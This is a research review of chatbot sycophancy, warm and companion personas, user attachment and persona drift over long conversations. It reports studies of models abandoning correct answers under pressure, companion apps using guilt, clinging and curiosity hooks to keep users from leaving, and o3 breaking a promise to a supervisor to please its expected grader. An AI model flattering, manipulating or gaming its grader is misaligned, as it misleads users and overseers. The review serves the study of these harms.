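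### Sycophancy before preference training

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. If supervised fine-tuning or pretraining causes most of the sycophancy, better ratings will not remove much of it.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy dropped a correct answer under pressure, sided with the user's stated opinion, and flattered people who asked for personal advice. In all nine comparisons (three tests on three families), the model's sycophancy score after fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. The biggest change at an earlier stage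 was on the advice test, where scores rose from 41–53% after pretraining to 75–84% after fine-tuning.

This is strong evidence against blaming preference training alone, but it has a large gap because many of the fine-tuning examples came from commercial chatbots that had themselves gone through preference training. A small model that imitates these examples could pick up a tendency to agree that the larger model learned from raters. The developers of the commercial models do not publish enough information to check this.

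Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a larger effect than Yang and colleagues did in one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. Preference training raised the rate at which the model gave in to pushback from 12% to 32% in the test by Blank and colleagues, but only from 60.5% to 63.8% in the test by Yang and colleagues. The difficulty of the tests probably explains most of the difference. Blank and colleagues had the user send one short challenge, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", while Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last with citations. The fine-tuned model already gave in to those rebuttals more often than not before preference training, which left less room for a rise.

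The increase that Blank and colleagues found also had little to do with approval. Much of OLMo 3's preference data pairs a "preferred" reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, with a "rejected" reply from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B. The developers assumed that the larger model's reply would be better, and no one compared the two. But Qwen3-32B also gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and OLMo learned to do the same. Training on these pairs alone produced a 35% rate of giving in, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%. Yet the replies looked harmless, and among about 260,000 pairs in the whole dataset, the team found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact and none in which the model gave in wrongly.

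The choice of data also matters in a second model family, Tülu 3. Its developers drew the replies from a wide range of models and had GPT-4-class judges choose between them.

Preference training on that data slightly reduced how often Tülu gave in. When Blank and colleagues retrained the same fine-tuned model on pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why studies disagree about where sycophancy begins. It separates deferring to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B", from dropping an answer after the user objects. Models do the first straight after pretraining, when a professor's claim already moves them more than an unreliable stranger's. The pretrained models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without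 giving a reason, but every post-trained model gave in more often, including those that had only been fine-tuned. Yao and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions, so the difference between the two behaviours may be less clear in open conversation. Still, learning from human writing may be enough to produce the first behaviour, while the second depends on how developers turn the model into an assistant.

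### Whether people return to a flattering chatbot

Developers have a commercial reason to keep sycophancy if users like it. The Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a study that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. Eleven AI models told people they were in the right 49 percentage points more often than other humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

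Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, reports a similar result from Hall and Hart, who had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more, but those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer messages and felt they had learned more. The chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effects as the validating one.

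In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 participants each hold a short conversation about a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version of GPT-4o, without telling them which was which. When asked which version they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

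A rating collected right after a reply captures how the rater feels about it but not what the advice leads to. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because raters who share a misconception will mark down the correction. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 used thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users, who were rating replies to their own messages.

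To study repeated exposure, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no chatbot for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. People with the sycophantic version felt more understood by it from the start, and this feeling grew faster than in the neutral group. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the growth can't have come from stored facts about the user. By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, but spent no less time with other people. These average effects in ordinary users are small and far from delusion, but they show that a person's attachment to a chatbot can deepen over weeks even if the chatbot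 doesn't change.

### Siding with the grader

Training might teach a model to produce whatever the grader rewards, rather than specifically to agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training.

Researchers took two copies of each version of o3 they tested and trained them on thousands of made-up memos, articles and similar documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished at any cost. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, on a coding task that it could complete only by breaking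 the promise. In an early version of o3, the copy trained to expect a grader that rewards finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. In a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 over the course of training. Tests of coding style showed the same trend when the grader conflicted with another authority, but results changed little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

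This was one training run on coding tasks, and its rewards did not depend on pleasing a user in conversation. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. If chatbots do learn something similar from approval ratings, their sycophancy would adapt to the user rather than always take the form of agreement. They might flatter users who seem to want flattery and be blunt with those who seem to want bluntness. That would fit the logs of harmful conversations, but no one has yet run the experiment on chat.

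### A tendency present from the first message

Any tendency to agree too readily that a chatbot learns in training is present from the start of a conversation. Longer conversations are riskier even if this tendency stays constant. A chatbot that wrongly agrees with 5% of false claims will do so about once if the user makes 20 such claims, and about five times if the user makes 100.

A tendency created by training may not show until the user does something to trigger it. When Yao and colleagues put "I think the answer is X" before a question, with X a wrong option, post-trained models switched to X on 12 to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. When the user said the same thing after the model had answered, they switched on 61 to 100%. Only the text given to the models differed, so the user's objection brought out a readiness to give in that training had created.

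Something in the context has to change for the rate of agreement to rise during a single conversation. ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks plain explanations of pi before it told him that he had found a new kind of mathematics. A fixed tendency to agree does not explain why the flattery came later.

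## Does a warm or companion-like persona cause harm?

A chatbot that learns to sound caring may also learn to avoid contradicting people, which could explain some of the flattery. Many developers want a caring tone. OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and apps such as Replika sell friendship or romance.

A warm persona could cause harm by leading the chatbot to endorse more false claims, or by leading the user to become attached to it and find it harder to stop talking to it. "Attachment" can refer to the chatbot's conduct or to the user's state. Researchers can measure the chatbot's attached conduct by counting statements such as "I need you" in the text. To measure the user's attachment, such as sadness when the conversations end, they have to ask the user or watch what the user does. The two can occur separately, since a person can grow attached to a chatbot that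 never professes any feeling, or be put off by one that professes a great deal.

### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer tone makes models less accurate. They started from 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o rewrote each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. The team then fine-tuned five models (a small and a large Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o) to imitate the rewritten replies, without using raters or a reward.

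The team checked that the models had become warmer by using GPT-2, a small older model, to calculate how much more likely each reply was after an opening such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer. Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the team tested the models after two passes.

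Each original model and its warm version then answered the same questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points. (The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.)

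Real users rarely send a bare question, so the team also added a sentence about the user's feelings, relationship with the chatbot or reasons for asking. In some versions the user also stated a wrong answer, as in "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
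| The question and how much was at stake | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of deference to the chatbot | 5.2 |
| The question and an emotion (average of three) | 8.9 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warmth reduced accuracy most when the user sounded sad. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, so the effect does not seem to come from emotion in general. One possible reason is that human writers are especially reluctant to correct someone who is already unhappy.

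The rows with false beliefs measure sycophancy most directly, but not all of the extra errors in them are sycophantic. In the same analysis, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher than the originals' when the message contained neither a belief nor an emotion. The gap was 12.1 points when the message contained both, so more than half of it was present without them.

Some of those earlier errors may be a kind of agreement, because a question can suggest a false idea. In a summary published under the same title, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response". That reply treats the idea as promising, even though the user has not said that coughing works.

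### Is warmth itself to blame?

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of what is in the training data. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. Fine-tuning alone therefore does not explain the warm models' mistakes.

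The warm models were about as capable as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who ran only these tests would probably have missed the problem. The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained more errors, but the warm models' error rate was still 6.99 points higher after the team adjusted for length.

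A system prompt asking for warmth had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. When users stated false beliefs, it lowered Qwen's accuracy by up to 14 points and the larger Llama's by up to 12. An operator can therefore cause some of the harm with a system prompt, without retraining the model.

The experiment does not show which part of warmth causes the harm. The training increased expressions of empathy, words such as "we", informal language and validating language, which is already close to agreement. GPT-4o may also have softened some facts when it rewrote the replies, and the team could have missed this because they compared only 50 of them with the originals. Training one model on empathy without validation, and another on validation without empathy, would help separate their effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' supportiveness rubric has the same problem, because it rewarded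 both validation and kindness.

A chatbot can, in principle, be warm without always agreeing with the user. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophancy from "unconditional amiability", in which a chatbot always likes the user and never shows anger or contempt. An amiable chatbot can still correct a mistake or decline a request. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, though they have not tested whether this keeps a chatbot both warm and honest.

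All of these tests used single messages. They show that a warm model is more likely to endorse a false claim, but not whether warmth makes a long conversation get steadily worse. That depends partly on whether the persona lasts.

### Cold and sarcastic personas over 100 turns

In a long conversation, a chatbot may not keep the manner that its instructions describe. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, wrote 100 scripts with the help of a language model, each with 100 user messages, about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash went through every script three times, once in their default manner, once under a system prompt that asked for sarcasm and once under a prompt that asked for a cold, machine-like consultant. An automated judge scored the 90,000 replies on seven-point scales. The measure of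 interest was the distance from the default:

distance = |score with the persona − score in the default manner|

The team calculated it message by message, so that both scores answered the same words from the user.

Over the first 33 turns, the cold-persona prompts lowered empathic language by 2.6 to 3.2 points relative to the default, depending on the model. Across the 100 turns, however, the cold personas' empathic language rose by 0.82 points in DeepSeek, 0.63 in GPT-4o-mini and 0.48 in Gemini, and their replies also became more human-like. Late in the conversations, the gap between the cold personas and the default was still roughly 72 to 85% of its original size.

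Sarcasm faded faster in two of the models, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini. They began almost three points from their defaults on the scales for harmful, upsetting and inappropriate replies, and ended just over one point away. Gemini barely changed, from 3.80 to 3.65. In a separate test with one mental-health message, Gemini was also the only model that accepted a deliberately harmful persona, and it did so in all 100 attempts. GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the instruction every time, and DeepSeek's service blocked it or returned an error.

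The movement towards the default also depended on the subject. Over 100 turns, the cold persona's distance shrank by 1.29 points in conversations about mental health and 0.92 in medicine, but by about 0.6 in finance and entertainment. Of these four subjects, mental health is therefore the one where a user who asks for a detached chatbot is least likely to keep one.

These results don't fit well with the idea that chatbots simply grow warmer as they talk. The gap between the cold persona and the default shrank by more than the cold persona's scores rose, which suggests that the default replies became slightly less warm over the same 100 turns. Brooks's ChatGPT instead became more flattering, so something other than the number of turns must have contributed, perhaps his own excitement.

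The scoring also leaves some doubt about the size of the drift. For every reply, the judge was given three examples that people had already rated, matched to the persona, the subject and the stage of the conversation. There were only 36 examples, one for each combination. If the late examples for the cold persona were warmer than the early ones, they could have led the judge to score late replies as warmer. The judge's scores for human-likeness also differed from the average human rating by a mean of two points out of seven, far more than the drift of 0.3 to 0.8 points that the team found. The scores for empathic language are better evidence because their average error was 0.4.

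Each script also followed a plan in which the user's situation developed, so the content changed as the conversation grew longer. The software trimmed older messages from long conversations, so late replies did not depend on everything that had come before. Still, three models from three companies all moved towards the default manner their developers had given them. If that default is warm, a user's request for distance may offer only partial protection.

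### What companion apps do when the user says goodbye

Developers of companion apps choose a persona that invites a bond. When a user says goodbye, the companion's reply can show how far it will go to prolong the conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

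In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others implied that being left would hurt them or described holding the user back by force. The sixth app, Flourish, did none of this in 200 attempts. Its maker is a public benefit corporation that presents it as an aid to wellbeing. (The abstract describes 1,200 "real farewells", but a language model wrote the conversations, and the 37.4% leaves out Flourish. With it, the figure is 31%.)

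These companions had exchanged only four messages with the user before the farewell, so a long relationship could not have produced the clinging replies. Flourish also shows that a companion can let the user leave. But the apps differ in their models, instructions, characters and business aims, so comparing them can't show which matters most. The researchers picked popular characters at random on three of the apps. Users write many of the characters on such platforms, and Knox and colleagues note that Character.ai offers one called "possessive boyfriend", so users may have asked for some of the clinging.

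De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows averages from both experiments.

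| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

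The reply that was most effective at keeping people in the conversation hinted that the chatbot had more to say, and people stayed out of curiosity. It expressed no affection. The needy reply, which came closest to a declaration of love, kept people for less than half as long and made many of them want to quit the app. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed in any of the groups. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, as if to a person, including one who told the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

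A chatbot that acts attached can therefore prolong a conversation without making the user attached. People may stay because they are curious, annoyed or polite. The same experiments suggest that user complaints would lead a company to remove the needy replies but keep the curiosity hook, because the hook made people stay longest and put no one off. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Both are short, and a chatbot's plea might have more effect after months of conversation.

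### Why companions might cling

Knox and colleagues set out possible causes of several harmful traits in AI companions. The most relevant trait here is "high attachment anxiety", which covers neediness, jealousy and distress when the user spends time elsewhere. In a well-known early case from 2023, the journalist Kevin Roose told Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was happily married, and it replied that he was not, because he was in love with the chatbot. Replika users have described companions that asked them not to date anyone else.

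Several causes could lead to that result:

- Training text contains plenty of jealous lovers, in fiction and in online forums, and a model can continue in their voice.
- A company may train or select models for engagement, as the makers of the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce explicitly did, and clinging may raise it.
- Designers may want a believable character, and a believable lover has needs.
- Short product cycles leave little time to see what a relationship is like after six months.
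- Users may choose a jealous character because they enjoy it today, even if they would rather not depend on it.

Knox and colleagues have not tested these hypotheses. The list is useful mainly because the causes call for different remedies. If the clinging comes mainly from fiction, a company with no interest in engagement could still release a clinging chatbot by accident, and would have to train the habit out. If it comes from rewarding engagement, it should decline when a company changes what it rewards. The audit of the six apps fits both accounts. Flourish's makers may have had less reason to reward engagement, or they may have instructed its persona more carefully.

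Knox and colleagues describe an experiment showing that a machine's expressed feelings can change what people do. Researchers randomly assigned people to a small robot that either did or did not object fearfully to being switched off. People left it on more often when it objected, and many gave compassion as the reason. Similar protective feelings may also matter in long conversations in which a chatbot says it is awakening, because the user may want to rescue the chatbot as well as believe its claim.

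### Steering a chatbot towards a relationship

Short experiments cannot show whether people become attached over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for a month and controlled how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. They count simulated emotion, self-disclosure, humour and claims of lived experience as relationship-seeking.

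The team used a steering vector on the larger Llama 3.1 model. Instead of subtracting one average from another, they trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship (W) and the other avoided it (C). Training adjusted the vector v to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

loss = −log σ( d × β × [ log(P_v(W) / P(W)) − log(P_v(C) / P(C)) ] )

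P is the unmodified model's probability of writing the reply, and P_v is that probability after the team adds d × v to the model's internal activity. The number d is +1 or −1 at random, β is a fixed number, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. When d is +1, the loss falls if adding v makes W more likely and C less likely. When d is −1, the loss falls if subtracting v makes W less likely and C more likely, so the same vector can push the model in either direction.

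During the trial, a multiplier λ set how strongly the team added the vector. At λ = 0 the model behaved as usual. The team used −1 and −0.5 for colder versions and 0.5 and 1 for warmer ones. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, without becoming less coherent. Steering was also harder for users to override than a prompt. When simulated users asked a strongly steered model to change its manner halfway through, its score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while prompted models' scores moved by about four points.

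The vector also affected sycophancy, which rose on a standard test from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a somewhat narrower range of λ. This result supports the finding of Ibrahim and colleagues by a different method, since the model was not fine-tuned on warm replies. It also makes the trial harder to interpret, because participants with a relationship-seeking chatbot probably met more agreement too, and some of their attachment could be a response to that agreement.

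### Four weeks with 2,028 people

The main study enrolled 2,028 adults, chosen to resemble the UK population in age, sex and ethnicity. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 stayed to the end. The team randomly assigned each person a value of λ, a subject for the conversations and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier sessions. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the other half debated UK policy.

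Participants answered most questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Each effect of relationship-seeking is the difference between the two settings that steered the chatbot to be warmer and the two that steered it to be colder, not the difference from the unsteered model.

At the end of each week, people rated how sad they were that the conversations were over. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress, and relationship-seeking raised it by 6.04 points. It also raised how likely people said they were to seek AI companionship in future by 5.83 points, after adjusting for their answers before the trial. These are modest shifts on a 100-point scale, but the participants were ordinary adults who used the chatbot for only minutes a day. The table compares other effects of relationship-seeking with those of emotional topics.

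| Outcome (0–100 scale) | Relationship-seeking chatbot | Emotional topics |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot was engaging | +7.4 | no clear effect |
| Chatbot was helpful | no clear effect | −4.3 |
| User felt understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| User relied on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| User was comfortable disclosing personal things | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Chatbot was more a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |

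Separation distress, the wish for future companionship and the chatbot's appeal all peaked at a moderate level of this behaviour, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that almost-human robots can cause. The needy farewells that put people off in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues may also have exceeded that level. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like λ = 0.28 without any steering, more than halfway from neutral to the peak.

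Users also grew more attached to the chatbot as its appeal faded. They rated the relationship-seeking versions as 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They also felt less understood over time, and this decline was faster with the warmer versions. Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across the whole study, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues borrow terms from addiction research to describe people wanting the chatbot more while liking it less.

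The evidence for that description is weaker than for the average effects. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot altogether, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a slowly deepening bond. The team also sorted individuals by whether their liking fell and their wanting rose, however slightly, and 23% fitted that pattern. To express the risk, they used the number needed to harm:

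number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected in the exposed group − share affected in the comparison group)

For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a cold one, one extra person showed an early sign of possible dependence, though not an addiction. That is about four extra people in every hundred. When the relationship-seeking chatbot was combined with emotional topics and compared with a cold chatbot and politics, it was one extra person in every 11, or about nine in a hundred.

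At the end of the trial, participants could leave at once or spend a little more time saying goodbye, as a check on what they had said about their feelings. Overall, 44% said goodbye. The share was no higher on average with relationship-seeking chatbots than with cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 15.8% felt more negative towards the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions. Saying goodbye may sometimes be a sign of attachment and sometimes a matter of manners, as in the farewell experiments.

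This attachment did not improve people's lives in the ways the team measured. Relationship-seeking chatbots raised mood right after a session by about 2.5 points compared with the cold versions, but this benefit shrank over the month. Their effect on emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Their effect on loneliness and social connection was 0.04, also too small to distinguish from zero. A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot neither helped nor harmed the average participant's emotional or social health, though an average can hide serious harm to a few people.

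The changes in belief more closely resemble what happened in the harmful conversations. AI seemed more conscious to people who used relationship-seeking chatbots, and their belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings rose by 4.9 points. Most still didn't believe this at the end, but they had talked to a steered chatbot for only a few hours in total, far less than the heaviest users in the chat logs. The trial did not test whether participants developed delusions.

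### The effects of topic and memory

Emotional topics raised reliance by 8.61 points, about three times as much as relationship-seeking did. Reliance here means wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, or acting on what it said. The gap between emotional and political conversations widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. A user can therefore come to depend on a chatbot because of what they discuss, even if its persona stays the same.

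Part of the difference may come from the political conversations, in which the chatbot argued for a policy. People have less reason to keep worrying about a problem after a policy debate than after a conversation about their marriage. Compared with the political group, the people who discussed emotional topics found the chatbot less helpful and ended the month in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations). Real companion apps combine intimate topics with a relationship-seeking persona, and the study's estimate of dependence was highest for that combination.

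Memory had much less effect. In the memory condition, GPT-4o summarised earlier sessions, including facts about the user, their feelings and the chatbot's advice, and the summary went into the system prompt. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 in the group without it. Memory had no clear effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their psychosocial health, but it made the chatbot seem 3 points more like a friend and AI seem 4.5 points more conscious.

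A warm manner may have given people some of the same impression that the chatbot knew them, even without stored facts. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with relationship-seeking versions rated it 13.2 points higher on remembering their earlier conversations. These results concern how people feel about a chatbot. Memory could still make the chatbot agree more readily with false claims, but that is a question for separate experiments.

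To estimate the effect of repeated use, Kirk and colleagues compared the month-long group with 1,506 other people who had only one session. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month. Among people who had one session, a relationship-seeking chatbot made no clear difference to their interest in AI companionship a month later. But the team did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. Although both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, people who sign up for daily conversations and continue for four weeks may have been more inclined to grow attached from the start.

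## Does a longer conversation make the behaviour worse?

Length is an obvious suspect when a chatbot's behaviour gets worse during a conversation, as ChatGPT's did with Allan Brooks. But four things grow together as a conversation gets longer:

- the number of tokens that the model processes before each reply
- the number of turns, and with them the user's chances to object, insist or ask again
- the accumulated content, such as a theory, a pet name or a hundred earlier compliments
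- the distance between the newest message and the opening instructions in the system prompt

Each possible cause would need a different remedy. A company could limit the number of tokens by dropping old messages, or reduce the distance to the instructions by repeating them. Neither would help much if the cause is the content, since even a short summary of a delusional conversation can carry the delusion forward.

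### The number of tokens

Models weigh earlier text through a calculation called attention. Before producing a new token, the model gives every earlier token a score, s, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_t))

Every extra token adds a term below the line, so a longer text leaves less attention for each earlier token. How much less depends on the scores. Suppose the one token that matters has a score of 8. A thousand irrelevant tokens with a score of 0 would reduce its share from 100% to about 75%, but just three rivals with a score of 8 would reduce it to 25%. (These scores are invented, and a real model repeats the calculation in many parallel units called attention heads.)

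Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested how context length affects recall in small open models. The model had to recall a code from one sentence in its context, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". When the surrounding text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, a model with 1.5 billion parameters still answered correctly at least 96% of the time, even with 32,000 tokens in the context. When the surrounding text consisted of similar sentences about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Nearly all of this drop came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In a context of about 2,000 tokens, one such sentence typically cut the probability of the right answer to a quarter of its original value, and six or more cut it to about 3%.

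*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that models did worse on longer inputs even when the added text was only blank space, or when the experimenters hid it from the model's attention. Liu repeated the hidden-text test and also found a loss, of 11 to 18 percentage points on a multiple-choice exam. But in the secret-code task, hiding the neutral text lowered the score by 46 points, while leaving it visible didn't lower it at all. Hiding text leaves a long gap in the numbering of positions, which doesn't occur in training, so the gap may cause some of the loss. The blank-space result is harder to dismiss. About 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered one model's exam score from 59.1% to 36.0%, although the same amount of ordinary neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

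These experiments measure accuracy, not flattery or delusion. The closest test of sycophancy is Bhattacharjee and colleagues' neutral-text control, in which 32,000 extra tokens slightly lowered inappropriate agreement, so token count alone is unlikely to be the main cause. Liu's result suggests how a long conversation could still go wrong. If a chatbot has called a theory revolutionary fifty times and doubted it once, the repeated praise may interfere with its recall of the doubt. This is only an analogy, because Liu tested only the recall of planted facts.

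### The number of turns

A single extra turn can change how a model treats a false claim. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with false medical claims, using 500 questions and 1.2 million trials. The models sided with the claim in 2.53% of cases when the user made it in the first message, and in 6.99% when the user made it after the model had answered the question correctly.

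The two percentages measure slightly different things, because the first covers every question, including those the model would have got wrong anyway, while the second counts only cases in which the model abandoned a correct answer. Ping and colleagues also note that an earlier study, SycEval, found more sycophancy when the claim came in the first message. Their own result held for four of the five models and fits Yao and colleagues' finding that post-trained models give in more readily to an objection than to an opinion offered in advance.

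Citing several fake sources in the first message raised sycophancy from 1.99% to 3.08%, but citing them when challenging the model's answer lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67%. The models' written reasoning suggests a reason for the difference, since they spent more of it examining the sources after they had already answered. A bare objection more often led them to re-examine their own answer, which was associated with giving in. Brooks mostly asked for reassurance instead of disputing ChatGPT's answers, so this effect may have played little part in his case. The experiment also stops after two turns, so it can't show whether the fiftieth objection works better than the first.

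### The attention-decay hypothesis

The idea that opening instructions fade comes largely from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024). They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". At every round they replaced one copy's message with a test question, and a short program checked whether the other copy's answer still followed that copy's own system prompt. Across 200 conversations, the tested copy followed its prompt less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could only have picked up from the other's messages.

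To look for a cause, Li and colleagues added up the attention that went to the system prompt:

π(t) = sum of the attention shares of all system-prompt tokens, when the context holds t tokens

The prompt's share of the model's attention, π, stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between one reply and the next. If the model spread its attention evenly, the share would instead fall a little with every new token, and a prompt of 50 tokens would get 10% in a context of 500 tokens and 2.5% in a context of 2,000. Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified mathematical model. The chatbot's own words draw little attention away from the prompt because they resemble the text before them, whereas the other speaker brings in new material. On this account, the content of the new messages matters as well as their number.

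The team then increased the model's attention to the prompt by replacing π with π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and shrinking all other shares to match. At k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its instructions for longer but scored somewhat lower on a general-knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation also helped, and worked better than the attention change in the later rounds.

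Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show only that attention decay and drift occur together. They measured drift in the 70-billion-parameter model but illustrated attention decay in a 7-billion-parameter one. Boosting attention doesn't establish that the decay causes the drift, because more attention to an instruction would probably make a model follow it more closely, whatever had caused the drift.

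The hypothesis that opening instructions lose influence also does not by itself explain why a chatbot would declare its love or announce that it is waking up. If the instructions fade, the chatbot should return to the manner it learned in training, much as the cold and sarcastic personas did in the experiment by Reani and colleagues. That could still be dangerous if the instructions contained safety rules that training had not taught.

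### Later evidence on fading instructions

Persona drift also occurs without opening instructions that could lose their influence. In simulated conversations for *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models with no system prompt still showed internal activity that moved away from its usual pattern, furthest in conversations about therapy and philosophy. Part of this movement may be a response to the user's latest message rather than to the build-up of earlier messages.

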